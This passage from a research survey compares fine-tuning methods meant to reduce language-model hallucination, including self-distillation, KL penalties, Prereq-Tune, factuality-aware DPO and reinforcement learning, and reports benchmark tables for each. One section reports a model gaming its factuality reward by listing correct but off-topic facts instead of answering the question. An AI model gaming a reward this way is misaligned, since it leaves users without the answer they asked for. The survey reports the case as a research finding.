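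When models designed to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Recall Rewrite tests the base model by having it answer immediately in a single sentence. If the finished assistant will reason before it replies, this test would mark as unknown many facts that the assistant could recall, so the test should probably allow reasoning too.

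## Self-distillation: training towards the model's own predictions

Filtering demonstrations with any test of what a model knows will sometimes remove claims that the model does know and leave in claims that it doesn't. Self-distillation needs no such test, because it trains a model on text or next-word probabilities from a version of the same model. This keeps the fine-tuned model closer to what it was before. Most of this work aims to stop models from losing abilities, and only some of it measures factual accuracy.

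### The model's words and the model's facts

Training answers can match a model in their wording or their facts. Suppose a gold answer about a botanist reads "She authored two books on mosses and was born in 1874", and the model has never learned her birth year. The table gives invented probabilities for two words in this answer. The last column is for a copy of the model with the gold answer in its prompt.

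| Position | Next word | Model without the gold answer | Target in standard SFT | Copy that sees the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "She" | authored | 0.05 | 1 | 0.55 |
| | wrote | 0.70 | 0 | 0.35 |
| | anything else | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After "born in" | 1874 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.97 |
| | 1871 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| | anything else | 0.91 | 0 | 0.02 |

Standard SFT treats "wrote" as just as wrong as any other word that isn't "authored", although the two mean the same. The copy with the gold answer in its prompt gives "wrote" some probability, so training towards its probabilities puts less pressure on the model to change its style. But the prompt also contains the year, so the copy favours 1874 almost as strongly as standard SFT does. If the copy rewrote the whole answer as "Born in 1874, she wrote two books on mosses", the wording would be something the model might choose, but the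 year would still be a fact the model never learned.

A model that does not know the year spreads its probability over many years only when it is not given the gold answer. Training towards those probabilities can therefore reduce the pressure to state the year with confidence.

### Rewriting the gold answer

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang et al., 2024) has a model rewrite the gold answers in its own words, then trains it on the rewritten answers. The prompt contains an instruction and its gold answer, labelled as a reference, and the model writes its own response using the reference as a guide. In FLAME, the model also writes the training answers, but without seeing the gold answer to the instruction.

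For maths problems, a program compares the final result in the rewritten answer with the one in the original answer, and restores the original answer if they differ. This is sensible for maths, but on factual questions it would override the model's own knowledge. For example, if the model changed 1874 to 1871 because the reference conflicted with what it had learned, the check would restore 1874.

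Rewriting protected the model's general behaviour well. Yang and colleagues started from Llama-2-7b-chat, which was already trained as an assistant and won 66.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons against an older OpenAI model. After standard SFT on school maths problems, the win rate fell to 23.4%, but after training on rewritten answers it was 66.7%. Rewriting also gave slightly higher accuracy on new maths problems, at 34.4% against 31.9%. After training on the human-written LIMA answers, the win rate was 59.4% with rewriting and 41.3% without.

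These gains may not carry over to a base model, which has no assistant style to preserve and may be bad at following the instruction to rewrite. They also provide little evidence about hallucination, because Yang and colleagues tested knowledge only with multiple-choice benchmarks, on which scores barely changed under either method. They didn't check the facts in the models' written answers.

### Gold-Conditioned Distillation

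Newer methods train on the probabilities of a copy that sees the gold answer, instead of on text the copy writes. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues have the model write an answer without seeing the gold one. A copy that sees the gold answer then gives probabilities for each next word in the model's answer, and the model trains to match them. On a tool-use task, the copy solved every example and stayed about half as far from the original model as a model trained with standard SFT (0.68 against 1.26 on a standard measure of difference). But the method aims to teach new material as well as preserve old abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) criticises it for treating the copy's predictions as the complete target, which favours learning over stability.

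Gold-Conditioned Distillation (GCD), which Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published in October, drops the step in which the model writes an answer. It moves through the gold answer word by word and compares two sets of next-word probabilities. The student is the model in training and sees only the question and the words so far. The teacher is a slowly updated copy that also has the full gold answer in its prompt, with a request to repeat it. For a question x and a gold answer y with T words, the loss is

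L(θ) = (1/T) ∑ₜ KL( π_θ̄(· | x, y, y_<ₜ) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y_<ₜ) )

Here π is a set of next-word probabilities, θ stands for the student's weights and θ̄ for the teacher's, and y_<ₜ is the part of the answer before word t. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = ∑ᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The loss is zero when the student's predictions match the teacher's, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to a word that has a high probability under the teacher. After each training step, the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's.

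Models learned new tasks slightly better with GCD than with standard SFT. Average accuracy on tool use and three sets of science questions was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher, depending on the model. The gain was clearest on tool use, where two of three models improved by about six points over five repeated runs.

Zhu and colleagues also examined how the training changed the probabilities of individual words at positions in the tool-use answers where the teacher gave the gold word a probability of 0.85 or less. There, the original model gave the gold word a probability of 0.10, which standard SFT raised to 0.94 and GCD to 0.86. The alternatives that kept some probability included "mass" for "weight" and "influenced" for "impacted". This shows that GCD preserves choices of wording, but it can't show what happens to unknown facts, because a position where the teacher copies a year with a probability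 of 0.97 would fall outside the sample.

Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether GCD reduces hallucination in written answers. The closest evidence is an experiment in which they taught three models 400 facts from recent news, then tested them on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Test | Before training | Standard SFT | GCD | Shenfeld and colleagues' method |
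|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | News questions | 1.5 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 10.3 |
| | TruthfulQA | 58.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | News questions | 1.0 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 7.8 |
| | TruthfulQA | 53.5 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | News questions | 0.3 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 5.8 |
| | TruthfulQA | 54.5 | 38.5 | 40.2 | 53.4 |

GCD training lowered TruthfulQA scores by 14 to 22 points, about as much as standard SFT. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues lowered them far less, but the models also learned few of the news facts. Shenfeld and colleagues had reported that their method teaches new knowledge better than SFT. After GCD training on tool use, which adds few facts about the world, Qwen2.5-3B still scored 52.8 on TruthfulQA. Learning unknown facts therefore seems to cause the drop, even when the targets are soft. This isn't certain, because the news and tool-use answers also differ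 in length and format.

### A penalty for drifting from an earlier copy

Kaplan and colleagues use a teacher that never sees the gold answer. They first train the model for one epoch (one pass through the data) on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question-and-answer format. They then freeze a copy of this lightly trained model and continue SFT on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's predictions:

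L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ)

L_distill(θ) = τ² × average over positions of KL( softmax(z_frozen/τ) ‖ softmax(z_θ/τ) )

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss. The z values are the raw scores a model gives to possible next words, which softmax turns into probabilities. The weight λ sets the penalty's strength, and the temperature τ sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

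A model can still learn 1874 under this penalty, even if the frozen copy gives it a probability of only 0.04. With λ = 1, and τ = 1 for simplicity, the loss at each position is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the SFT target and the frozen copy's probabilities. The year 1874 would get (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52, and 1871 would fall from 0.05 to 0.025. The gold year becomes by far the most likely answer, while every other year keeps half the probability the frozen copy gave it.

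When Kaplan and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model instead, the model took much longer to learn new facts and was less accurate on known ones. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that penalizing the model for moving away from the original made it learn substantially less of the news, unless the penalty was weak.

The main experiment used Qwen 2.5 1.5B and equal numbers of known and unknown facts. The last column gives accuracy on facts that the model already knew but didn't see in training.

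| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| SFT with the penalty | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| SFT on attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

With the penalty, accuracy on the other known facts ended about two points below its peak, compared with about 15 without it, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Results were similar for two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both ended at about 95% with the penalty and 85% to 86% without it.

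Restricting the weights directly worked less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods, including a penalty on how far the weights moved and training only a small set of added weights. None got above 84% on the known facts while still teaching the model the new ones.

Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination narrowly, counting only wrong answers to questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their measure would count no hallucinations if the trained model invented a birth year for every botanist it had never heard of. The drop from 15 points to two is strong evidence that the penalty prevents forgetting, but it doesn't show that the model has stopped guessing. The training answers still state facts the model doesn't know, and the SFT part of the loss still trains it to state them.

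### The attention-only alternative

A language model's layers contain attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different words, and feed-forward weights, which seem to hold much of its factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the attention weights taught the model the format but almost none of the unknown facts. The model reached 94.6% on the known facts in the training set and kept 93.1% on known facts outside it.

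This looks like an easier alternative to removing unknown claims, because the training answers can stay as they are. However, Kaplan and colleagues report in their appendix that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting in the 7B and 8B models. They prevented it only when they trained a single component of the attention weights and froze everything else. The experiment also leaves open whether a model that can't store the new facts still learns to answer when it should decline.

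### The test on ordinary instructions

To test whether the results hold for ordinary training data, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca demonstrations. They tracked accuracy on 229 short questions that the original model could reliably answer. They also measured helpfulness on 200 AlpacaEval instructions by comparing each answer with a reference answer, counting a tie as half a win.

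| Training | AlpacaEval score | Known facts correct at the end | Change from the highest score in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| SFT with the penalty | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| SFT on attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

The penalty preserved known facts without a visible loss of helpfulness. The AlpacaEval differences between the three trained models are too small to rank them, since with 200 instructions chance can move a score by about seven points in either direction. The untrained model's score ranged from 37.8% to 39.8% across three evaluations.

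The factual gain is also less certain than in the main experiment. The 5.7-point gap between standard SFT and SFT with the penalty is about 13 questions. Standard SFT reached 86.9% after three epochs, the highest score in any run, and lost accuracy only in the last two epochs. Stopping then would have preserved these facts at least as well as the penalty did, though perhaps with a lower AlpacaEval score.

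### What interference means for removing unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues traced the forgetting to interference by teaching the model which countries various invented places were in. When the names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", learning 10,000 new facts lowered accuracy on real places by about 10 points. When the names were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", accuracy fell by only two points. With a million new facts, the drops were 39 points with realistic names and four with codes. The researchers argue that similar names have similar representations inside the model, so teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes it towards placing Milan there.

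If this is right, the number of unknown facts in a training set is a poor predictor of the damage. A filter could focus on unknown facts about subjects that resemble ones the model knows well. That might not narrow the filtering much in practice, because most people and places in real training answers have ordinary names.

Removing the unknown facts from the training data still preserved accuracy on well-known facts best, at 95.8%, five points higher than with the penalty. The penalty is more useful when developers want the model to learn the unknown facts or can't reliably identify them.

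However, removal unexpectedly lowered accuracy on facts that the model knew only weakly, meaning that it never gave them as its first answer but sometimes produced them when sampling. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy on these facts fell from about 15% to 17% before training to 4% to 5% after training on known facts, whereas standard SFT left it at about 14%. The training set contained only facts the model always got right, so a filter that also kept less reliable ones might avoid this loss, which would fit the KaFT results.

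The interference results show that a learned habit of guessing can't explain most of the forgetting, since the random codes were just as unfamiliar and did little harm. But they don't rule out such a habit, because it would mainly affect questions the model could never answer, and the experiments didn't score those.

### Lowering confidence in risky facts

PRISM, the method of Xu and colleagues, also keeps the gold answer and adds a penalty, but only on words that state facts. Each sentence in a gold answer has a risk score from 0 to 1, which is higher when its facts have weaker support. A sentence that relies on an earlier one takes on that sentence's risk if it is higher. The loss is

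L = L_SFT + λ × (1/N) ∑ₜ αₜ × (−log(1 − pₜ))

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to the gold word at position t, and N is the number of fact-stating words. The added term grows as the model becomes more confident in the gold word. The weight αₜ equals the sentence's risk if the word passes two checks, and is zero otherwise. The gold word must already be the model's first choice. It must also remain the first choice after PRISM multiplies its probability by one minus the risk and shares out the rest among the other words.

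Suppose the model gives 1874 a probability of 0.60 and its next choice 0.10. At a risk of 0.2, these would become 0.48 and 0.13, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.9, they would become 0.06 and about 0.24, so the penalty doesn't apply. A risk of 1 would leave the gold word with no probability, so the formula never penalises the claims with the worst scores.

PRISM also targets a different problem from knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. Its risk score measures how well supported a claim is, whereas Becker and colleagues restrict answers to what the base model knows. A true birth year that the model never learned would have a low risk score and get little or no penalty. Even if the score were high enough, the penalty would start only once SFT had made that year the model's first choice. PRISM can therefore limit a model's confidence in a new fact, but it doesn't stop the model from learning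 to state it.

The average over three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest gain could easily be noise, and two of the four values of λ that Xu and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B scored below standard SFT. As in their comparison of NOVA, the tests supply reference passages, so even the larger gains don't show that the models state fewer facts they don't know.

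### Teaching the facts first

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, keep the facts in the training answers and make sure the model knows them before SFT begins. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two removable sets of added weights, called LoRA modules:

1. Train a knowledge module on the facts in the gold answers, with each fact in several wordings.
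2. Freeze it, and train a skill module to produce the gold answers while the knowledge module is in place.
3. Remove the knowledge module and use the original model with the skill module alone.

In the formal terms of knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, other methods shrink an answer until its claims fit within K(M_base). Prereq-Tune leaves the answer R alone and temporarily enlarges the knowledge:

C(R | P) ⊆ K(M_base + knowledge module)

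During the second step, the botanist's birth year is something the model knows, so the skill module gets no practice in guessing it.

The facts don't have to be real. For biographies, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and built several knowledge modules with different facts about each person. One module might contain only a person's birth year and another only the birthplace. They trained the skill module to write biographies that matched whichever knowledge module was in place, so it learned to state only the facts the model currently had. Real people wouldn't work as well, because the base model might already contain the facts that a module leaves out.

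Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on the same 183 people that the FLAME study used. The table shows the percentage of correct claims, with the average number of claims per answer in brackets.

| Training | Biographies | Medical topics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 32.7 (20.8) | 69.9 (9.2) |
| FLAME's self-written answers | 30.3 (18.2) | 67.9 (9.8) |
| Only subjects the model is likely to know | 41.2 (15.4) | 65.9 (8.1) |
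| Invented facts, no knowledge module | 15.4 (20.6) | 64.4 (8.9) |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3 (16.0) | 74.4 (9.1) |

Biographies from Prereq-Tune and standard SFT contained about seven correct claims each, but Prereq-Tune's had only about nine wrong claims, compared with 14 for standard SFT. Prereq-Tune's answers on medical topics were also more accurate without being shorter. On biographies, simply filtering out subjects the model was unlikely to know achieved about two thirds of the gain, but on medical topics this filter did worse than standard SFT.

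The invented facts were very harmful without the knowledge module, so the module accounts for the improvement. To test the mechanism more directly, Liu and colleagues built two new knowledge modules with conflicting facts about people the skill module had never seen. The model gave the facts from whichever module was in place about 95% of the time. Without either module, it did no better than a model that had never encountered these people.

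Kaplan and colleagues' later work suggests another reason the method might help. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, removing the knowledge module should also remove much of that interference, though nobody has tested this. Liu and colleagues trained a separate skill module for each kind of task, so their results don't show whether one module could learn the full range of an assistant's work this way.

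## Preference training and later stages

Developers rarely stop at SFT. A common next stage is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Most of the work below uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt x with preferred answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, it minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] )

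π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model saved before this stage. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

Unknown facts pose the same risk in preference training as in SFT. If the preferred biography of a botanist gives a birth year the model never learned, and the rejected one leaves it out, training rewards the model for stating a year. But preference pairs can also make an answer full of wrong guesses less likely, which SFT can't do.

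### The pilot on pairs

Lin and colleagues tested both possibilities in their biography pilot with Llama-2 7B. In one experiment, the base model wrote both answers in each pair, and the preferred answer was the one with the higher FActScore. In the other, the base model wrote the preferred biography using Wikipedia passages it was given and the rejected one without them. The table compares each result with that of the SFT model trained on the same kind of answer.

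| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on self-written biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| DPO, more factual self-written over less factual | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| SFT on Wikipedia-backed biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, Wikipedia-backed over self-written | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Preference training on pairs of the model's own biographies raised the score to 41.6. That is slightly above the prompted base model's 39.1, a score that SFT on self-written answers had failed to reach. The biographies were about as long as before, so brevity doesn't explain the gain. Training the model to prefer the Wikipedia-backed biographies lowered the score by 12 points and added 11 wrong claims per biography.

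The damage is much larger than in SFT, where Wikipedia-backed answers did only about two points worse than self-written ones. One likely reason is that DPO has no natural stopping point. The training pressure in SFT fades as the model's predictions come to match the training answers, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers widens. With β at 0.1, a model that has already made the preferred answer ten times likelier relative to the rejected one still gets 89% of the initial pressure. The pilot model seems to have overshot. The Wikipedia-backed biographies it was trained to prefer contained about 35 claims each, slightly fewer than the unaided ones, but it wrote nearly 48.

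The two experiments differ in how they labeled preference pairs, as well as in whether the model knew the facts. The first used FActScore to check every pair, while the second always labeled the Wikipedia-backed biography as the better one. That label was right on average but must have been wrong for some pairs.

### A separate reward for factual accuracy

For ordinary prompts, Lin and colleagues had to combine accuracy with helpfulness. In their conventional version of DPO, the fine-tuned Llama-2 70B wrote several answers to each prompt and graded them from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the instruction. They then trained the model on pairs of its own better and worse answers. Long, detailed answers tend to get higher grades under this kind of scoring, and the average AlpacaEval answer became 64% longer.

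Factuality-aware DPO, the second half of FLAME, adds another set of pairs:

1. Take the answers the model has already written to each fact-seeking prompt.
2. Give each answer a factuality reward, which is the share of its atomic claims that retrieved passages support.
3. Pair the answer with the highest reward, as the preferred one, with the answer that has the lowest.
4. Discard the pair if the two answers' instruction-following grades differ by more than 0.5.
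5. Train on the remaining 3,315 factuality pairs together with the conventional ones.

The fourth step presumably stops the factuality pairs from also teaching the model to prefer a more or less helpful kind of answer.

The table gives FActScores for the 70B models, with the numbers of correct and wrong claims per biography in brackets. "Mixture" is the SFT model trained on self-written answers to fact-seeking prompts and human answers to the rest. The win rate compares each model with the one trained with human answers and conventional DPO.

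| SFT answers | Preference pairs | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 44.7 (21.1 / 26.8) | 38.6 | 54.4 | 27.1% |
| Human | Conventional | 42.3 (24.6 / 35.0) | 41.6 | 52.9 | 50.0% |
| Human | Factuality only | 47.1 (19.8 / 23.9) | 48.2 | 57.9 | 40.8% |
| Human | Both | 44.9 (23.7 / 30.3) | 45.0 | 56.4 | 51.7% |
| Mixture | None | 49.5 (19.9 / 19.5) | 41.4 | 54.2 | 29.1% |
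| Mixture | Conventional | 46.3 (24.0 / 28.7) | 43.9 | 55.0 | 50.4% |
| Mixture | Both | 47.9 (25.9 / 28.5) | 48.7 | 58.9 | 51.2% |

Conventional DPO made biographies less accurate from either starting point, mostly by adding wrong claims, but it improved scores on Alpaca Fact. Much of the gain from SFT remained. The mixture's lead on biographies was 4.8 points before preference training, 4.0 after conventional DPO (46.3 against 42.3) and 3.0 after training on both kinds of pairs (47.9 against 44.9).

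Even the complete method produced less accurate biographies than SFT alone, although each contained six more correct claims. On the more varied prompts, the complete method gave the best scores in the table. Most of the gain on Alpaca Fact came from the factuality pairs, which added 4.8 points to the 2.3 from the SFT answers. On biographies, the SFT answers added 4.0 points and the pairs 1.6.

When Amatya and colleagues repeated the FLAME study, the full method helped more than the SFT stage alone, so the factuality pairs may be more dependable than the SFT stage.

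Lin and colleagues also varied how they built the pairs. Using all prompts instead of only fact-seeking ones raised the biography score from about 45 to 46.8 but lowered the win rate from 51.7% to 46.8%. Checking only the sentences that the model classified as factual removed nearly all of the benefit (42.9), probably because the classification was poor. Combining both rewards into a single number, with five times the weight on factuality, made little difference.

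The complete method seems to have taught the model to adjust its level of detail to the subject. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the conventional model wrote a long biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a much better-known actor. The two examples are hand-picked, but they fit the averages.

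### Letting the model judge its own answers

FLAME needs an outside source to decide which answer is more accurate. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's own judgement instead. The method samples several answers to a prompt, and GPT-3.5 splits each answer into claims and writes a question for each claim. The model is then given each question with the claim as a proposed answer, and chooses between "True" and "False". An answer's score is the average probability the model gives to "True" across all its claims. The top-scoring answers are used as the preferred ones and the rest as the rejected ones.

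The untrained model was overconfident as a judge, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it for that role. They had it answer about 82,000 questions several times and compared each answer with the correct one. They then trained the model to label its right answers as true and its wrong answers as false. The method is less self-sufficient than its name implies because it relies on correct answers from outside the model, though nobody has to check the biographies.

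With Llama-2 7B, the biography score rose from 40.5 to 42.7 using the untrained judge and to 46.5 using the trained one. Correct claims per biography rose from 8.8 to 12.1 and wrong ones from 12.7 to 14.4, so the model made more claims and a larger share of them were correct. Choosing answers by how consistently the model repeated their claims gave 42.7, the same score as the untrained judge.

A model can often recognise a right answer that it fails to produce. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Llama-2 7B answered 54% of questions correctly in the usual way. After training as a judge, it ranked the right option highest 70% of the time. The judge was much weaker on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Given one right and one wrong answer to a question, it rated the right one as more likely to be true only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.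 Training a model on preference pairs it judged itself may therefore reinforce its misconceptions, as training on SFT answers it wrote itself can.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on narrow factual tasks. Si and colleagues later applied this method, and the factuality-only version of FLAME's DPO, to Llama-3-8B after ordinary SFT on all of Alpaca or Alpaca-GPT4. Biographies improved, but MT-Bench scores for following instructions fell in all four cases:

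| Training | Alpaca: biographies | Alpaca: MT-Bench | Alpaca-GPT4: biographies | Alpaca-GPT4: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.4 | 51.9 | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Factuality-only DPO | 47.2 | 46.7 | 46.3 | 56.2 |
| Self-judged pairs | 48.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 53.1 |

The complete FLAME method that Lin and colleagues recommend includes conventional pairs to protect helpfulness, so this experiment doesn't test it. The result also conflicts with theirs for factuality-only pairs, which raised the win rate from 27.1% to 40.8%. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

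### Rewarding accuracy without losing the question

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), a later Meta study that shares three authors with FLAME, also found a large loss of helpfulness, and found a way to avoid it. The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it to reason before answering. For SFT, they had the model write ten answers to each prompt and trained it on the most accurate one. For DPO, they paired answers whose share of supported claims differed by more than 10 percentage points and whose lengths were within 10% of each other. They limited the length difference because accurate answers tend to be shorter, and the model could otherwise learn just to write less.

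They then replaced DPO with online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and learns from the reward each one earns. For an answer with F supported claims out of T, the reward was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers it to the original model's answer, otherwise 0]

The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The table shows averages over six sets of factual prompts, and the win rate is measured against the original model.

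| Training | Share supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (accuracy and quality) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (accuracy only) | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning (accuracy and detail) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |

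DPO and reinforcement learning reached almost the same accuracy, but judges preferred the DPO model's answers to the original ones only 38% of the time. Matching the lengths of the pairs did not prevent this. The last two rows suggest that this happened because, without the quality term, the model could earn a high reward with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

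Training for accuracy therefore doesn't have to make a model unhelpful. The result depends on whether the reward or the choice of pairs also accounts for helpfulness. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead starts from ordinary preference pairs and uses a true-or-false label on each answer to correct for cases where the preferred answer is the less factual one.

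Chen and colleagues used the same claim-checking procedure, VeriScore, in training and the final test, though with different models running it. Some of the gain may come from claims that pass VeriScore but are false, and no human checked the answers.

### Recall filtering compared with later stages

These results leave open whether a developer who plans several later stages still needs to fix the SFT answers. OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a partial test because its developers published copies of the model after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. Becker and colleagues compared these copies with two versions they trained from the same 7B base model using SFT alone. One learned from the original Open Assistant answers, and the other learned from answers that Recall Rewrite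 had edited to remove claims the base model couldn't recall.

| Model | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: coverage | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official SFT | 77.9% | 6,939 | 9 | 30.7% | 4,638 |
| Official DPO | 76.6% | 7,566 | 200 | 45.7% | 5,230 |
| Official reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 7,235 | 229 | 51.8% | 4,860 |
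| Open Assistant SFT | 77.9% | 7,830 | 3 | 37.3% | 5,347 |
| Recall Rewrite SFT | 82.7% | 6,730 | 120 | 47.3% | 3,730 |

On WildHalu, the later official training stages barely changed accuracy, while fine-tuning on recall-filtered answers raised the share of supported claims by almost five points over Open Assistant SFT. The filtered model also beat the final official model by four points, though it produced 7% fewer supported claims.

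On biographies, the final official model did better than the filtered model. It made about 1,100 more supported claims and only about 370 more unsupported ones, even though it described 109 fewer people. Official DPO had already made the largest difference. It raised refusals from 9 to 200, but total supported claims still increased because the remaining biographies were much fuller.

The final official model has a reported FActScore of 72.4 on biographies, compared with 56.6 for the filtered model. Excluding refusals narrows the gap, with scores of roughly 49 and 43. Even then, the official model may benefit from declining more of the difficult names.

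The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the official models were trained on different and much more data. It shows that later stages can greatly reduce errors about obscure people, where the model mainly has to learn when to decline, but that they may do little to correct errors on more ordinary subjects.

Nobody has yet put the recall-filtered model through the same DPO and reinforcement learning as the official one to test whether the gains add up. On biographies the gains may overlap, since both filtering and the later stages teach the model to refuse. The later stages help less on WildHalu, so filtering might still improve results there. FLAME's results are somewhat encouraging, because most of its SFT advantage on biographies lasted through conventional DPO. However, its SFT model hadn't learned to refuse, and preference pairs that favour detailed answers could undo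 refusal more easily than a change in which facts the model states.

### What developers report doing

Meta had adopted the underlying principle by 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. The developers took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one. They then sampled several answers from Llama 3 without showing it the passage, and had it grade those answers against the passage. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as training data.

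This method adds new demonstrations without changing existing human answers, so it can teach a model when to decline, but it doesn't remove unknown facts from the rest of the training set. It also tests only facts that the model has seen. If the model consistently fails, it may therefore know the fact but be unable to recall it, though it is taught to refuse either way. Meta also collected a small set of labelled answers on sensitive topics where the pre-training data was often contradictory or wrong, because agreement with that data would be a poor guide.

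Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice for Google's current open models. The fine-tuning data includes examples that encourage hedging, refusals and attributing statements to supplied text. Google DeepMind found that these examples improved factuality scores without lowering other scores, but the report gives no figures and does not explain how the developers chose the examples.

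For the Chinese model *JT-Safe-V2*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) used a later training stage to improve the SFT data. They first fine-tuned a model on roughly 100,000 demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to turn it into a stronger "expert". The expert answered every prompt in the SFT collection several times. The researchers removed demonstrations for prompts it never answered correctly, treating them as noise or labelling errors, and repeated those for prompts it answered correctly only some of the time.

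For factual questions, this method works much like the filters that select what a model already knows, though for a different purpose. It would remove a correct but obscure birth year as if it were a labelling error. Repeating the partly known examples is consistent with the KaFT results. But an expert model that has learned to reason before answering may recall facts that the base model can't, so some of the remaining demonstrations may still require the base model to guess.

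## How much accuracy is recovered, and how much comes from refusing

Most of the methods so far were evaluated with their own models, data and tests, so their gains aren't comparable. Becker and colleagues ran the only experiment that compares several of them directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on five versions of the Open Assistant demonstrations, using the same training settings. One version kept the human answers. The others came from FLAME, UNIT-cut (which deletes the claims to which the model assigns the lowest probability), Evidence Rewrite (which checks the model's drafts) and Recall Rewrite (which queries the model about each claim in the human answer).

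| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Coverage | Share supported | FActScore (refusals count as 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Human (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| | FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4% |
| | UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1% |
| | Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4% |
| WildHalu | Human (standard SFT) | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 74.4% |
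| | FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 74.4% |
| | UNIT-cut | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| | Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 78.3% |
| | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 84.1% |

FLAME did no better than standard SFT, probably because its unchecked drafts contain the model's own errors. The other three methods raised the share of supported claims on both tests.

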